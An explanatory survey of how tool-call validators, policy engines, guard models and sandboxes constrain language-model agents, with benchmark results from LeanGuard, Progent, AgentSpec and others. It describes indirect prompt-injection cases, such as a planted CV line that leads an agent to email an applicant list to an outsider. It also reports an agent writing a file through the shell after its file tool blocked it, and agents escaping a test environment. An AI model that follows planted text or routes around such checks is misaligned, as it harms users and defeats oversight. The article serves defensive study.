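# Tool-call validators and policy engines for language model agents, and how they change measured safety

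## What a tool call is and where it can be checked

A language model agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, software carries it out, and the model reads the result before proposing the next action. The model proposes each action as a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, such as sending an email, reading a file or making a bank transfer. Tool-call validators and policy engines are programs that inspect each call before it runs and allow or block it, regardless of why the model proposed it.

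Developers use such checks to guard against instructions planted in material the agent reads, ordinary mistakes by the model, and breaches of an organisation's rules, such as a refund that an airline's policy excludes. A check changes how safe the agent is and how much work it gets done. It also changes what a safety test measures, because a forbidden call does no harm if the software never runs it.

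### One action through the loop

An office assistant built on a language model might have two tools, `read_file` and `send_email`. A user asks it to summarise the job applications in the hiring folder and email the summary to Julie, a colleague. The software around the model, called the harness, builds a prompt from the operator's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the user's request. The model responds with a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names a tool and its arguments, here `read_file` and the folder's location. The harness parses that text, runs the function and appends the output to the prompt as more text. With the applications in its prompt, the model produces a call such as `send_email(to="Julie", subject="Applicants", body="...")`. The harness runs this call and returns a confirmation. The model then writes a message with no tool call, which ends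 the loop.

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which compares coding agents with operating systems, describes a model in isolation as a function from a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) to a probability distribution over the next token, with no side effects. All effects, such as changes to a mailbox, come from the harness, the software that runs the model. The paper likens a tool call to a system call, the fixed interface through which an ordinary program requests a file or a network connection from an operating system. But an operating system treats the program as potentially hostile, while an agent's harness by default runs whatever the model outputs with the full authority of the user who started the agent.

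A defence can act at five points on this path. During training, the model's developer can fine-tune it to give planted instructions less weight than the user's. At the prompt stage, the operator can add rules and warnings, mark outside text as untrusted, or filter that text before the model reads it. The harness can inspect a proposed call before running it. During execution, the operating system can limit what the tool reaches. Finally, software can inspect outgoing data and hold back, for example, a message whose contents derive from a confidential file.

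In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divide defences more coarsely into model-level, input-level and system-level. They observe that filtering or marking the input generally relies on learned behaviour and gives no hard guarantee. The distinction between learned behaviour and hard guarantees matters throughout the study of tool-call checks. An in-prompt defence is a safety rule or warning in the text the model reads, which the model may or may not follow. An out-of-prompt defence is a check or restriction that software enforces outside the model. Model-level behaviour is what the model proposes or refuses before any outside check acts.

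### Instructions and data in one stream

The simplest defence is a sentence in the standing instructions telling the model to treat the contents of files as data and never to follow instructions inside them. This may well help, but it cannot serve as a boundary because, as *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out, language models operate directly on text and lack a formal way to distinguish instructions from data. The harness can put markers around the job applications, but the markers are also tokens, and whether the model treats them as a boundary depends on what it learned in training.

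Other areas of computing separate instructions from data with mechanisms that don't depend on the content of the text. A processor can mark a region of memory as writable or executable but not both, so bytes that arrive as data cannot run as code. A database can accept a prepared statement, which is a query with gaps in it, and treat whatever fills the gaps only as values. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several American universities and elsewhere, draws both comparisons. It finds no counterpart inside a language model, which processes trusted and untrusted text as a single stream of tokens.

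Prompt injection exploits this. In the direct form, a user types the unwanted instructions. In the indirect form, which is more serious for agents, someone plants them in a web page, email or document that the agent will read while working for somebody else. Suppose a job applicant adds a line to a CV asking for the full list of applicants to be emailed to an outside address. If the model follows it, it makes a second `send_email` call in the same format as the first, and a harness without checks runs both. In an experiment, Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a group of cooperating agents to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, and an instruction planted in the applicant database led one agent to add an email to an outsider.

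Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would leave problems. An agent that uses an unfamiliar web service has to follow that service's documentation, so banning it from following any instructions found in data would make it considerably less useful. Planted text can also cause harm without giving instructions. For example, a false account number on an invoice can end up as an argument in a payment that the user requested.

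### The reference monitor

Computer security has an older way of handling a component that nobody can trust, which is to leave it untrusted and check what it asks for. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported the work of a panel for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and had to assume that one of them might be hostile. The panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program with a list of what that user may do. It set three requirements:

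- The mechanism must be tamper-proof.
- The system must always invoke it.
- It must be small enough for analysis and testing whose completeness someone can assure.

One commercial system of the time met none of the requirements. Its operating system suspended the memory checks while it worked on a user's behalf, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to examine fully, and testers had penetrated it in several security exercises. Anderson also warned against relying on "tiger teams", groups that try to break in as a test. They can find flaws, but if they fail to break in, the system's security is still unknown. Similarly, an agent's security is still unknown after it withstands a fixed set of attacks.

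*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists complete mediation among its design principles, which means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. For an agent, every action with consequences must pass through the check. The paper also lists least privilege, which gives each program only the permissions its job requires, and fail-safe defaults, which grant access by explicit permission instead of listing what to exclude. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred explicit permission because a mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to allow something that normal use may never reveal.

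The trusted computing base is the set of components whose failure could break the security of the whole system. Anything outside it can misbehave without gaining more than its permissions allow. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* puts the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the written policy and the reference monitor inside the base, and leaves the model and most tools outside. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, divides them the same way.

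Li and colleagues applied Anderson's requirements to current defences. Rules in the prompt fail all three because the model may ignore them, planted text enters by the same channel and can override them, and nobody can verify a rule whose effect depends on a neural network. Checks that intercept tool calls outside the model can meet the first two, but only on the paths they cover. In tests of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, the file tool blocked writes outside the working folder, but a shell command could still make them. When the researchers let a real model choose its actions, it wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked it. Five runs are too few to estimate a rate, but any one of them shows that the checks did not cover every path.

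### Four checks on one email

A validator checks that a single call is well formed and that its arguments are allowed. For an email, it checks that the recipient is a valid address, the body is text, and the attachment is under the size limit. If the operator has restricted recipients to company addresses, the validator stops the planted email to the outside address. If any valid address is allowed, the email passes because the call is well formed.

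A policy engine evaluates the call against written rules and returns allow or deny. The rules can consider more than the call's arguments, such as who the user is or which tools have already run. For example, a rule might forbid email to outsiders once the agent has opened a hiring file. If the engine tracks file access correctly, this rule blocks the planted email every time, but it also blocks a recruiter's legitimate email to an outside interviewer. How well a policy engine works depends largely on what the rule language can express and who writes the rules.

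A guard model is a second model that checks whether the proposed call should run, usually by comparing it with the user's request. It can flag an email addressed to somebody else when the user asked for one to Julie, so no one has to write a rule about hiring files in advance. But the verdict is still a model's output, and the text being checked may include the attacker's words. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes such monitors as "unpredictably probabilistic". Their error rates vary with the model and the task.

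A sandbox is an execution environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses a tool can reach. It does not assess the purpose of a call. If the assistant's tools can connect only to the company's mail server, a script that tries to upload the applicant list to another machine fails, but the planted email still gets out because it goes through the mail server. Products often combine these mechanisms. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has permission rules, a model that assesses actions and an optional sandbox.

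### Whether to treat the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, first released in May 2026 and since revised, argues that the model is an untrusted component and that the surrounding system must enforce security. Part of its argument is that attackers repeatedly evaded model-based defences in computer vision and have continued to do so in language models with little extra effort. Unlike an image classifier, an agent sits inside a larger system with an identifiable action boundary, the set of interfaces through which it reaches protected resources. A policy enforced there applies equally whether an action results from planted text, a plain error or the model's own objectives. Under the paper's definition, a prohibited action that the system blocks before execution is not a security violation.

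The researchers support this with eleven real attacks on products such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Claude Code. They trace every attack at least partly to a failure of information flow, meaning that data moved somewhere it should not have. In the Claude Code case, a planted instruction led the agent to read secret keys, and a command that the product ran without human approval could send them off the machine. The researchers identify the missing protections after the fact, but they do not test whether an agent with all of them in place would still be useful.

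The researchers would use the model for reasoning and planning but have its protected actions authorised independently. The main objection is that sufficiently robust models, with model-based defences around them, make this unnecessary. The researchers grant that model-level defences can substantially reduce successful attacks, and that outside controls take engineering effort and make agents slower and less useful. But they argue that permission resting only on the model's interpretation is unreliable, because natural language is ambiguous. An explicit policy states the constraint independently of that interpretation, though making the policy match what people intended remains an open problem. They also argue that model behaviour is fragile, because it can vary between runs and, even with the randomness removed, an adversary's change to the input can produce the prohibited action. Adding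 a guard model does not fully solve this, since attackers can prepare one attack for the model and another for the guard and use them together.

I find this reply convincing against the claim that a robust model can provide a guarantee.

It leaves open how large the remaining risk is, which depends on how often current models follow planted text and on what their tools can do. A second objection is that a capable enough agent will find a hole in whatever confines it. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The researchers attribute the incident to incomplete mediation and related failures, and they deny that it proves containment impossible.

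### What the experiments count

Experiments on these checks often report two rates. The attack success rate is the share of attack trials in which the attacker reaches the goal. Benign success is the share of ordinary tasks, without an attack, that the agent completes. The two rates have to be read together because an agent that refuses every call scores close to zero on both. A weak model can also have a low attack success rate because it fails at the attacker's task as well as the user's. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models tended to be easier to attack.

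The AgentDojo benchmark tests whether an agent can complete office, messaging, travel and banking tasks through tool calls when the material it reads contains instructions planted to divert it. The first version combines 97 user tasks with attacker goals to make 629 security cases. Ordinary code, not a language model, checks whether the user and the attacker got what they wanted. An attack therefore counts as failed whether a validator blocked the attacker's call or the model never proposed it.

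*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks, offers some evidence on the dispute about robust models. Against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defence, a fixed attack succeeded in under 10% of cases. Adding PIGuard, a filter that looks for planted instructions, reduced this to zero, but benign success fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. AutoDojo's own attacks succeeded against the filtered agent in 8.2% of cases overall and 13.2% in banking. Because PIGuard screens text instead of enforcing rules on calls, the drop in benign success is weak evidence of how a policy engine would affect it.

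τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench have no attacker; they test whether a customer-service agent can solve a simulated customer's problem through conversation and tool calls while following the company's written policy. The original covers retail and airlines, and Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, added a telecom setting where the customer, played by another language model, also has tools, such as a switch for the phone's airplane mode. In telecom the score depends only on the final state of the simulated world, so a breach of policy that leaves no trace there goes uncounted. The simulated customers make mistakes too: Barres and colleagues found errors in 40% of retail conversations, 12% of them critical to the outcome by one reading of their figures,

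 and a lower error rate of 16% in telecom, where the tools constrain what the customer can do.

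## Rules that decide each tool call

A customer-service agent of the kind τ²-bench tests might have a tool called `issue_refund`, which takes an order number and an amount. Suppose a customer paid $120 for an order, and the shop doesn't allow total refunds on an order to exceed what the customer paid. The agent proposes a refund of $80, then another $80 on the same order a few turns later. The policy engine needs a rule that allows the first call and denies the second. Whether anyone can write that rule depends on the information the engine has when it decides.

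### From the form of a call to its history

The most basic rule is a schema check, which compares the call with the tool's declared format. For a refund, the order number must be a string, the amount must be a positive number, and the call must contain no unknown fields. This check blocks a call with `amount="eighty"` but allows both $80 refunds.

An argument condition also restricts the argument values in a call. Suppose the policy limits a single refund to $120 and the agent issues two $80 refunds for a $120 order. The engine checks each call separately and admits both, so the customer receives $160. Lowering the limit doesn't help, because a $60 limit would block a legitimate $80 refund and still admit three refunds of $60.

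The shop's actual policy is about the order, so the engine has to read stored state. Let T be what the customer paid, R the total of earlier refunds on the order, and a the proposed amount. The rule is

R + a ≤ T

The first call brings the total to 0 + 80 = 80, which is below 120, so the engine allows it. The second would bring it to 80 + 80 = 160, which is above 120, so the engine denies it. The engine would allow a second refund of up to $40. Rules on stored state can also require that the order belongs to this customer and has arrived.

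Some conditions depend on earlier events that the shop's database may not record, such as whether the customer confirmed the refund or whether the agent looked at the order before changing it. The engine needs its own log of the run to check these conditions.

The log also closes a gap in the refund rule. If the payment service is slow, the agent may retry a refund before the first call has returned an answer. The database still shows R = 0, so the engine admits both calls. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy engine that prevents this by recording a reservation before the tool runs. The reservation and any quota it used up stay in force while the outcome is unknown, so the $80 counts from the moment the engine releases the first call. However, if a refund fails without an error message, its reservation blocks a legitimate retry until someone finds out what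 happened.

### Single calls, relations, times and meanings

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, sort policies for agents into four classes by what a decision depends on:

- An action-local policy decides on the current call alone, as the limit of $120 per refund does.
- A relational policy connects the call with data from earlier in the run. The limit on the order's total belongs here.
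- A metric policy adds time, for example by requiring consent within the last 24 hours.
- A content-semantic policy depends on what free text means, such as whether a message is abusive or a piece of advice is dangerous. Rules over structured data cannot decide this.

One example of a relational policy comes from AgentDojo's banking tasks. In each of two runs, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the inbox holds a supplier's invoice, and the transaction list shows earlier dealings with the account the agent pays. In the attacked run, the account number appears only in a planted email. The final call has the same form in both runs, so a rule that checks only that call can't distinguish them unless someone has listed the legitimate accounts beforehand. A relational rule can distinguish them by flagging payments to accounts absent from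 earlier transaction data.

Kekatos and colleagues measured the difference by replaying recorded runs of GPT-4o through a monitor. A rule that flagged every transfer fired on 79.2% of the successful banking attacks and 44.0% of the benign runs. A narrower rule that flagged only transfers to unknown payees fired on 70.0% and 24.0%. The GPT-4o recordings included only 25 benign banking runs, but across the 700 that AgentDojo has recorded for all models, the narrower rule raised 75 fewer false alarms. Because these tests replayed recorded runs, they don't show how an agent would have responded when a rule fired.

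A rule that depends on earlier events is useful only if those events are recorded. Kekatos and colleagues also tried five general rules, each requiring an approval before some type of risky action, such as a payment or a deletion. The rules fired on 70.1% of successful attacks and 29.3% of benign runs. The second figure is high because none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an approval. The user writes only one message, at the start, so a rule that requires approval for payments flags every payment. In τ-bench's recorded conversations, by contrast, the customer gave permission in words before a change in 52.5% of 1,980 cases. AgentDojo doesn't record times either, so the researchers wrote their own logs to test timed rules. The monitor passed a data export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export after 48 hours.

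The five rules do not separate unsafe records from safe ones well in the content-semantic class. On R-Judge, a collection of labelled agent records, they fired on 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones. Most of the unsafe cases there involve leaked private information, misinformation or bad advice, which the structure of the calls does not reveal.

### The condition for admitting a call

LeanGuard combines such rules into one decision. Its policies are programs in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check proofs about programs. A policy contains permits, which mark calls as belonging to an authorised class; requirements, which add conditions that must also hold; and prohibitions, which block calls outright.

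For each proposed call the engine assembles a context c, made up of the call with its arguments, evidence about the current state, and the log of earlier events. Write p₁ to pₖ for the permits that apply to the call, r₁ to rₘ for the requirements and f₁ to fₙ for the prohibitions. The engine's decision is then

allow(c) ⇔ (p₁(c) ∨ … ∨ pₖ(c)) ∧ (r₁(c) ∧ … ∧ rₘ(c)) ∧ (¬f₁(c) ∧ … ∧ ¬fₙ(c)) ∧ ErrorFree(c)

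The engine allows the call exactly when at least one permit holds, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and no error occurred while it evaluated the rules. In the refund case, a permit might cover `issue_refund` for customer-service agents, while the requirements are that the order belongs to the customer, that the customer confirmed the refund, and that R + a ≤ T. The second refund fails the last requirement, so the engine blocks it however broad the permit is.

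The first bracket makes the engine deny calls by default. An "or" over an empty list is false, so the engine denies every call to a tool that has no permit. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended denial by default in 1975. It protects against forgotten tools, but it doesn't catch forgotten conditions, because an "and" over an empty list is true. If the policy's author permits refunds but forgets the limit on the total, the engine allows the second $80 refund.

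LeanGuard keeps an error distinct from a false condition and denies the call, because a missing fact could otherwise lead to approval. Suppose a prohibition blocks refunds on accounts with a fraud warning, and the lookup of the warning fails. An engine that treats the failed lookup as "false" would allow the refund because the fraud system is down. Similarly, treating a missing R as zero could let a call exceed the limit on the total. Anyone able to make a lookup fail could then obtain approval. Denying calls on errors means that faults can also stop legitimate work. In Sankar and colleagues' τ²-bench runs, LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls, 72 of them because of faults in the software connecting it to the benchmark.

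The evidence must come from a source that an attacker can't write to. LeanGuard takes its facts from the application's own records and its log, never from text inside a tool's output, so an email claiming that the customer has approved a refund changes nothing. Kekatos and colleagues tested the payee rule without such a precaution. When they planted a line resembling a directory entry for the attacker's account, the rule stopped firing on 94% of the 403 banking runs it had flagged. After they changed the rule to accept only accounts returned by a lookup that the agent had made, the planted lines had no effect, but an attacker who controls the lookup tool would still succeed.

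LeanGuard similarly binds each confirmation to the exact action, its arguments and the state of the records at the time, and accepts it only once. A customer's approval of one $80 refund therefore can't authorise another.

The policy language has three operators for conditions on the past. PREVIOUS holds if something was true at the preceding relevant event, ONCE if a matching event occurred at any earlier time, and SINCE if a condition has held continuously from some earlier event until now. Policy writers can limit each operator to a time window, or to events about the same customer, conversation or order. Without the second kind of limit, if a rule required the agent to look up an order before changing it, looking up any order would satisfy the rule.

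Sankar and colleagues prove that LeanGuard's evaluator agrees with an independent definition of what these formulas mean, for every possible history. Lean checks the proofs when someone builds the policy, so the agent doesn't have to wait for them. The theorem rules out bugs in the evaluation of rules. It doesn't establish that the rules match what the company wants, that the engine receives the correct state, or that every consequential call passes through the engine. It also doesn't cover how a conversation is turned into a record of consent. In the experiments, a separate model call stood in for the confirmation screen and sometimes produced wrong confirmations.

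### LeanGuard on customer-service tasks

Sankar and colleagues formalised the parts of τ²-bench's retail, airline and telecom policies that checks on tool calls can enforce, producing 45 rules for 43 tools. They ran five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 tasks each.

Without LeanGuard, the agents executed at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbids, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. Seventeen of these calls lacked a required earlier step, fourteen were incompatible with the state of the records, and three broke an outright rule, with one call counted twice. The true number may be higher because the researchers couldn't reconstruct afterwards whether customers had consented. With LeanGuard the number was zero by design, because the rules that define a violation here also decide which calls run. This result confirms that LeanGuard checked every call, but it doesn't show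 whether the rules are the right ones.

Partly for that reason, a language model also judged the conversations against the benchmark's written policy. It found a breach in 9.7% of conversations without LeanGuard and 5.6% with it. This is weaker evidence than the formal count because the judge was the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, itself one of the agents under test. The researchers audited its verdicts and found that some did not account for facts LeanGuard had used, such as a record that a customer was abroad. Others concerned rules missing from the formal policy, such as one against handing customers over to a human too early.

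LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls, only 17 of them because their arguments had the wrong format. Another 534 had no permit, and nearly all of those were attempts by telecom agents to operate the customer's own phone. It stopped 572 for lack of authority, most often because the customer had not confirmed a change or didn't own the record. It stopped 411 for missing or repeated earlier steps, though 164 of those were stopped only because of two rules stricter than the benchmark's policy. A validator that checked only schemas would have let almost all of the 1,702 calls through, although many would have failed at the tool anyway.

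Agents completed fewer tasks when the rules were enforced. Success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when LeanGuard simply refused a call, and to 70.9% when it also explained the refusal, though the second drop could be due to chance. Nearly all of the loss under plain refusals came from retail tasks, where success fell from 73.9% to 65.3%. One of the stricter rules, which allows only one modification per order, applied to these tasks and may explain part of the drop.

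Sankar and colleagues also tried correcting denied calls automatically. Lean searches a short list of edits that keep the user's intention and returns one only with a proof that the policy allows it. For example, if an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget, the search reduces a proposed payment of 70 to 40, provided the task allows a smaller amount. The search found an acceptable edit for 88 of 252 recorded denials caused by argument values, mostly by sending a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received these corrections, so the effect on task completion is unknown.

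### Why attacks and ordinary work fell together

The second experiment used DTap, a platform that tests agents against direct and indirect prompt injection in simulated workplaces. The researchers wrote one general policy and adapted it to 199 tools across seven areas of work. Every effect of a call needs an exact grant that specifies details including the user, the record, the operation, the maximum amount and when the grant is valid. Sensitive changes also need a confirmation given within the last ten minutes.

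In the tests, each session had grants to read the customer's own records and public data but none to write anything, and no confirmations were available. Under these read-only permissions, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, and that of indirect attacks fell from 22.3% to 3.8%. The success rate on benign tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

| Area | Benign success | Direct attack success | Indirect attack success |
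|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 75.1% → 75.3% | 55.1% → 2.4% | 13.0% → 1.2% |
| Customer service | 71.1% → 29.0% | 72.4% → 7.2% | 20.9% → 10.8% |
| Travel | 66.6% → 0.0% | 64.3% → 0.0% | 19.8% → 9.7% |
| Finance | 86.7% → 0.0% | 35.6% → 0.0% | 27.6% → 0.0% |
| Legal | 9.2% → 0.0% | 55.0% → 0.0% | 4.6% → 0.0% |
| Medical | 45.9% → 0.3% | 53.8% → 14.2% | 41.2% → 2.0% |
| Files and operating system | 22.2% → 3.0% | no such tests | 5.3% → 0.0% |

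The permissions explain both changes. In finance, placing a trade requires a write, whether an attacker or a customer requests it. No session has a grant for that write, so the engine denies both requests, and both rates fall to zero. In telecom, most attacks need a write but ordinary tasks rarely do, so the same permissions stop most attacks while blocking few ordinary tasks.

The failed tasks confirm this. Agents completed 1,918 benign cases without LeanGuard but failed them with it. In 810 of these, LeanGuard first intervened by denying a write that the session had no authority or approval for. In another 992, all medical, it first denied the patient's registration, which almost every other step depended on. The first intervention was for missing evidence, a malformed call or a tool whose effects the policy couldn't determine in only 103 cases, and in the remaining 13 LeanGuard never intervened.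 Outside the medical cases, LeanGuard lowered benign success from 60.2% to 24.3% and direct attack success from 59.9% to 2.5%.

So the 12.5% reflects the harm to legitimate tasks from withholding all write permissions, which no operator of a booking assistant would do, and the 5.9% reflects the protection gained. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that the read-only setting overstates protection compared with a policy that allows benign writes. If the policy permitted bookings, more customers would get their flights, but some other condition, such as the customer's confirmation, would have to stop an attack that makes a booking. The experiment doesn't measure how often such attacks would be stopped.

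LeanGuard allowed no calls that changed anything in the 289 attacks that succeeded despite it, and in 158 of them it allowed no calls at all. The harm was in the agent's reply, such as a misreported bill or a manipulated diagnosis, so these attacks belong to the content-semantic class.

### Permissions that follow the task

One way to avoid the read-only problem is to grant each task only the permissions it needs, as *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes. In the current version, a language model drafts a policy from the user's request and revises it as the agent learns more.

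A Progent rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments. The engine checks each call without using a language model. It tries the forbid rules first, then the allow rules, and blocks a call that matches none of them. A rule can also specify whether the engine responds to a denial by ending the run, asking the user, or returning an explanatory message to the agent.

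Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack, so the drafting model proposes adding the tools for reading email and posting messages. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the model proposes restricting posts to that recipient. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The drafting model also reads that email, and the instruction may lead it to propose allowing the forwarding.

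Progent applies a proposal at once if it narrows the policy and holds it for approval if it expands the policy. Let A(P) be the set of calls that a policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning it allows nothing that P blocks, and an expansion otherwise. Progent tells them apart with a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, which checks whether some call exists that P′ allows and P does not. The Slack restriction is a narrowing and takes effect automatically, while the extra tools and the planted email permission are expansions and need someone's consent. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only shrink, a property Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

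Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, with little change in benign success. But in both experiments the system automatically approved every expansion, to represent a careless user. The low figures therefore come from the quality of the drafted policies, not from monotonic confinement. Keeping the first policy fixed for the whole task was enough to reduce AgentDojo's rate to 2.5%. Denying all expansions gave the lowest rate of the automatic settings, and human review reduced it to zero. Only 6% of updates were expansions, which suggests that human review would not be very burdensome on tasks like these.

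Progent reduces attack success by fewer percentage points for models that already resist planted instructions better. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, it reduced attack success from 6.8% to 0.5%.

Progent's rules check only the arguments of the current call, so they can't take earlier refunds into account. To enforce the $120 total, an update after the first refund would have to replace "amount at most 120" with "amount at most 40". This update narrows the rule, so it needs no approval, but a language model has to propose it. The model might not do so, because Progent first has it decide whether a call warrants an update, and Shi and colleagues give writing files and sending emails as examples of calls that don't.

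Sankar and colleagues' comparison on τ²-bench weakly supports the same conclusion. They found that forbidden calls took effect in 2.6% of conversations with Progent and 2.0% without any guard, a difference that chance could explain. Task success was 66.9% with Progent and 72.7% without a guard. They defined "forbidden" by LeanGuard's own rules, and Progent's designers built it to stop planted instructions, so the result mainly shows that permissions fitted to a task don't automatically enforce a company's rules.

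Other researchers have objected to how much depends on the policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees require correct and complete rules, and that updates may loosen those rules when tool results contain an attacker's text. The solver prevents such loosening only if whoever approves expansions rejects the bad ones. Sequeira and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent-Sentry* that the approach is hard to scale because each agent needs its own policy, so they learn the limits of normal behaviour from past runs instead.

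### Rules for known hazards

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) starts from the opposite default. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. The trigger is an event, such as the agent being about to make a transfer. If all the conditions in the check are true, the response follows. For example, a rule for transfers can check whether the recipient is outside the user's family and, if so, ask the user to confirm. The response can also stop the agent, run a predefined action, or have the language model reconsider its plan.

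AgentSpec allows any action that doesn't trigger a rule. This makes it easy to add to an agent that already works, since nothing changes until someone writes a rule, but it also allows hazardous actions that the rule writers didn't foresee. Progent blocks calls by default, so a legitimate call fails if the policy writers didn't foresee it.

AgentSpec can express more about the past than Progent's rules can, although Kekatos and colleagues class both as languages for rules on the current call. An AgentSpec check is ordinary program code that can take the run so far as input, so a developer could use it to add up earlier refunds. The developer would have to write and test that code for each application. A language with operators such as ONCE and SINCE is meant to save that work.

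Wang and colleagues tested a simulated household robot on ten types of hazard, such as pouring water onto a laptop. The robot carried out up to 78.57% of the dangerous instructions in a category without AgentSpec's rules and none with them. Success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26% with the rules. For an agent that writes and runs code, the rules flagged 333 programs written in response to risky requests. The researchers, acting as the user, inspected these and let 58 run because they judged them harmless. In both tests they wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks they tested, so the results show that AgentSpec can express protection against known hazards but give little idea of how it would do against new ones.

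Evaluating the conditions took 2.83 milliseconds on average for the coding agent, whose runs lasted 25.4 seconds, and 1.11 milliseconds for the robot. Responses that involve a person or a language model take longer.

### Policy engines from Amazon and Microsoft

Cloud companies now offer such engines. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a service that sits at a gateway between agents and their tools. Developers write the policies in Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for permissions, or describe them in English for the service to translate. The engine evaluates each request outside the agent's code, and the service logs every decision for audit.

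The conditions AWS describes concern the user's identity and the tool's inputs. These are enough to enforce a rule that junior staff may refund at most $120 per call. A limit on total refunds per order would also require the amount already refunded, which another component would have to supply. The engine evaluates only calls that pass through the gateway, so mediation is complete only if the agent reaches every consequential tool through it.

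Microsoft's *ADR 0004* (March 2026), a design record for its agent governance toolkit, requires the policy engine to decide by rules written in plain data files or policy languages such as Cedar, and forbids using a language model to allow or deny a call. A rule gives the same answer each time, takes less than a millisecond by Microsoft's figures, and still works when no model is available. Guard models add tens to hundreds of milliseconds and can give different answers to the same question. Microsoft therefore considers them unsuitable for a control that people need to test and audit, and that must fail safely.

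According to the record, the toolkit's design also gives up the ability to judge open-ended text at the moment of the call. The toolkit can keep a refund within its limit, but it cannot tell whether the message sent with the refund misleads the customer. Such judgements have to happen elsewhere, for example when people draft the policies or review the results of a trial in "shadow mode", where the engine records its decisions without enforcing them.

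## Where the rules come from and what they miss

A policy engine can apply a rule correctly and still allow the wrong call, because the rule may not match what its author intended. Suppose the shop's manager wants refunds to cover only the goods, but T in the rule R + a ≤ T is everything the customer paid, including delivery. An engine that applies this rule correctly will allow refunds of the delivery charge. Proofs like LeanGuard's can't rule out this kind of error, because the manager's intention isn't written in a formal language.

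A small experiment suggests that the content of the rules can matter more than the choice of engine. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) gave the same facts and rules to a logic solver, to ordinary code with risk scores and thresholds, and to a language model. With the full rules, each judged all 20 test scenarios correctly, though 20 scenarios are too few to rank the engines. Performance fell substantially when the researchers removed some of the rules, including those about combinations of calls, such as reading sensitive data and then using the network.

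People can write the rules by hand, as in LeanGuard and AgentSpec. A program can compile them from a policy document, usually with a language model reading the text. A model can also derive permissions from the user's request, as in Progent.

### From a cancellation policy to guard code

The airline policy in τ-bench lets customers cancel within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline has cancelled the flight. Otherwise, holders of economy and basic economy tickets need travel insurance to cancel. The agent must also get the customer's explicit confirmation before cancelling. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM system that turns such passages into code.

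A language model first links the passage to the tool it restricts, `cancel_reservation`, and splits the passage into separate conditions. For each condition, it records the supporting sentences and writes examples of requests that comply with the policy or break it. One complying example is a request from a customer who has an insured basic economy ticket and meets the insurer's conditions. The model sets aside any condition that a check couldn't decide from the call, the conversation or the airline's data. A person can then correct the list.

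Next, a language model turns each example into a test with made-up replies from the airline's database. A test of the insurance condition might supply a three-day-old economy booking without insurance and pass only if the guard refuses to cancel it. The model writes a guard function, runs the tests and revises the function until they all pass or it reaches the attempt limit. In the deployed agent, the guard runs before every call to `cancel_reservation`. If a condition isn't met, the guard blocks the call and returns an explanation to the agent.

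These tests come from the same reading of the policy as the code, so if the model overlooks the insurance condition, no test covers it and a guard that doesn't check insurance passes. Zwerdling and colleagues therefore made their own mapping of policy passages to the 14 airline tools and wrote 61 tests for the six tools that change records. GPT-4o found 77% of the relevant passages, and 88% of the passages it chose were relevant. It did worse when the researchers added irrelevant rules to the document. Guards that GPT-4.1 wrote from the researchers' mapping passed 82% of the tests on average, compared with 75% for those it wrote from GPT-4o's mapping. The guards failed more often on requests they should have allowed, which the researchers attribute to faulty code that didn't run to the end.

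Even with these errors, the guards helped. The researchers ran the agent ten times on each of 22 tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. The agent succeeded in 45.0% of attempts with the policy only in its prompt, and in 68.5% with automatically generated guards. The share of tasks it got right all ten times rose from 22.7% to 50.0%. Repeating the policy before each action raised that share only to 27.3%. However, the experiment left out the benchmark's other 28 tasks, so it provides little evidence of how often the guards obstruct legitimate requests. Guards can't correct an agent that wrongly refuses a permitted cancellation, because they run only when the agent proposes a call.

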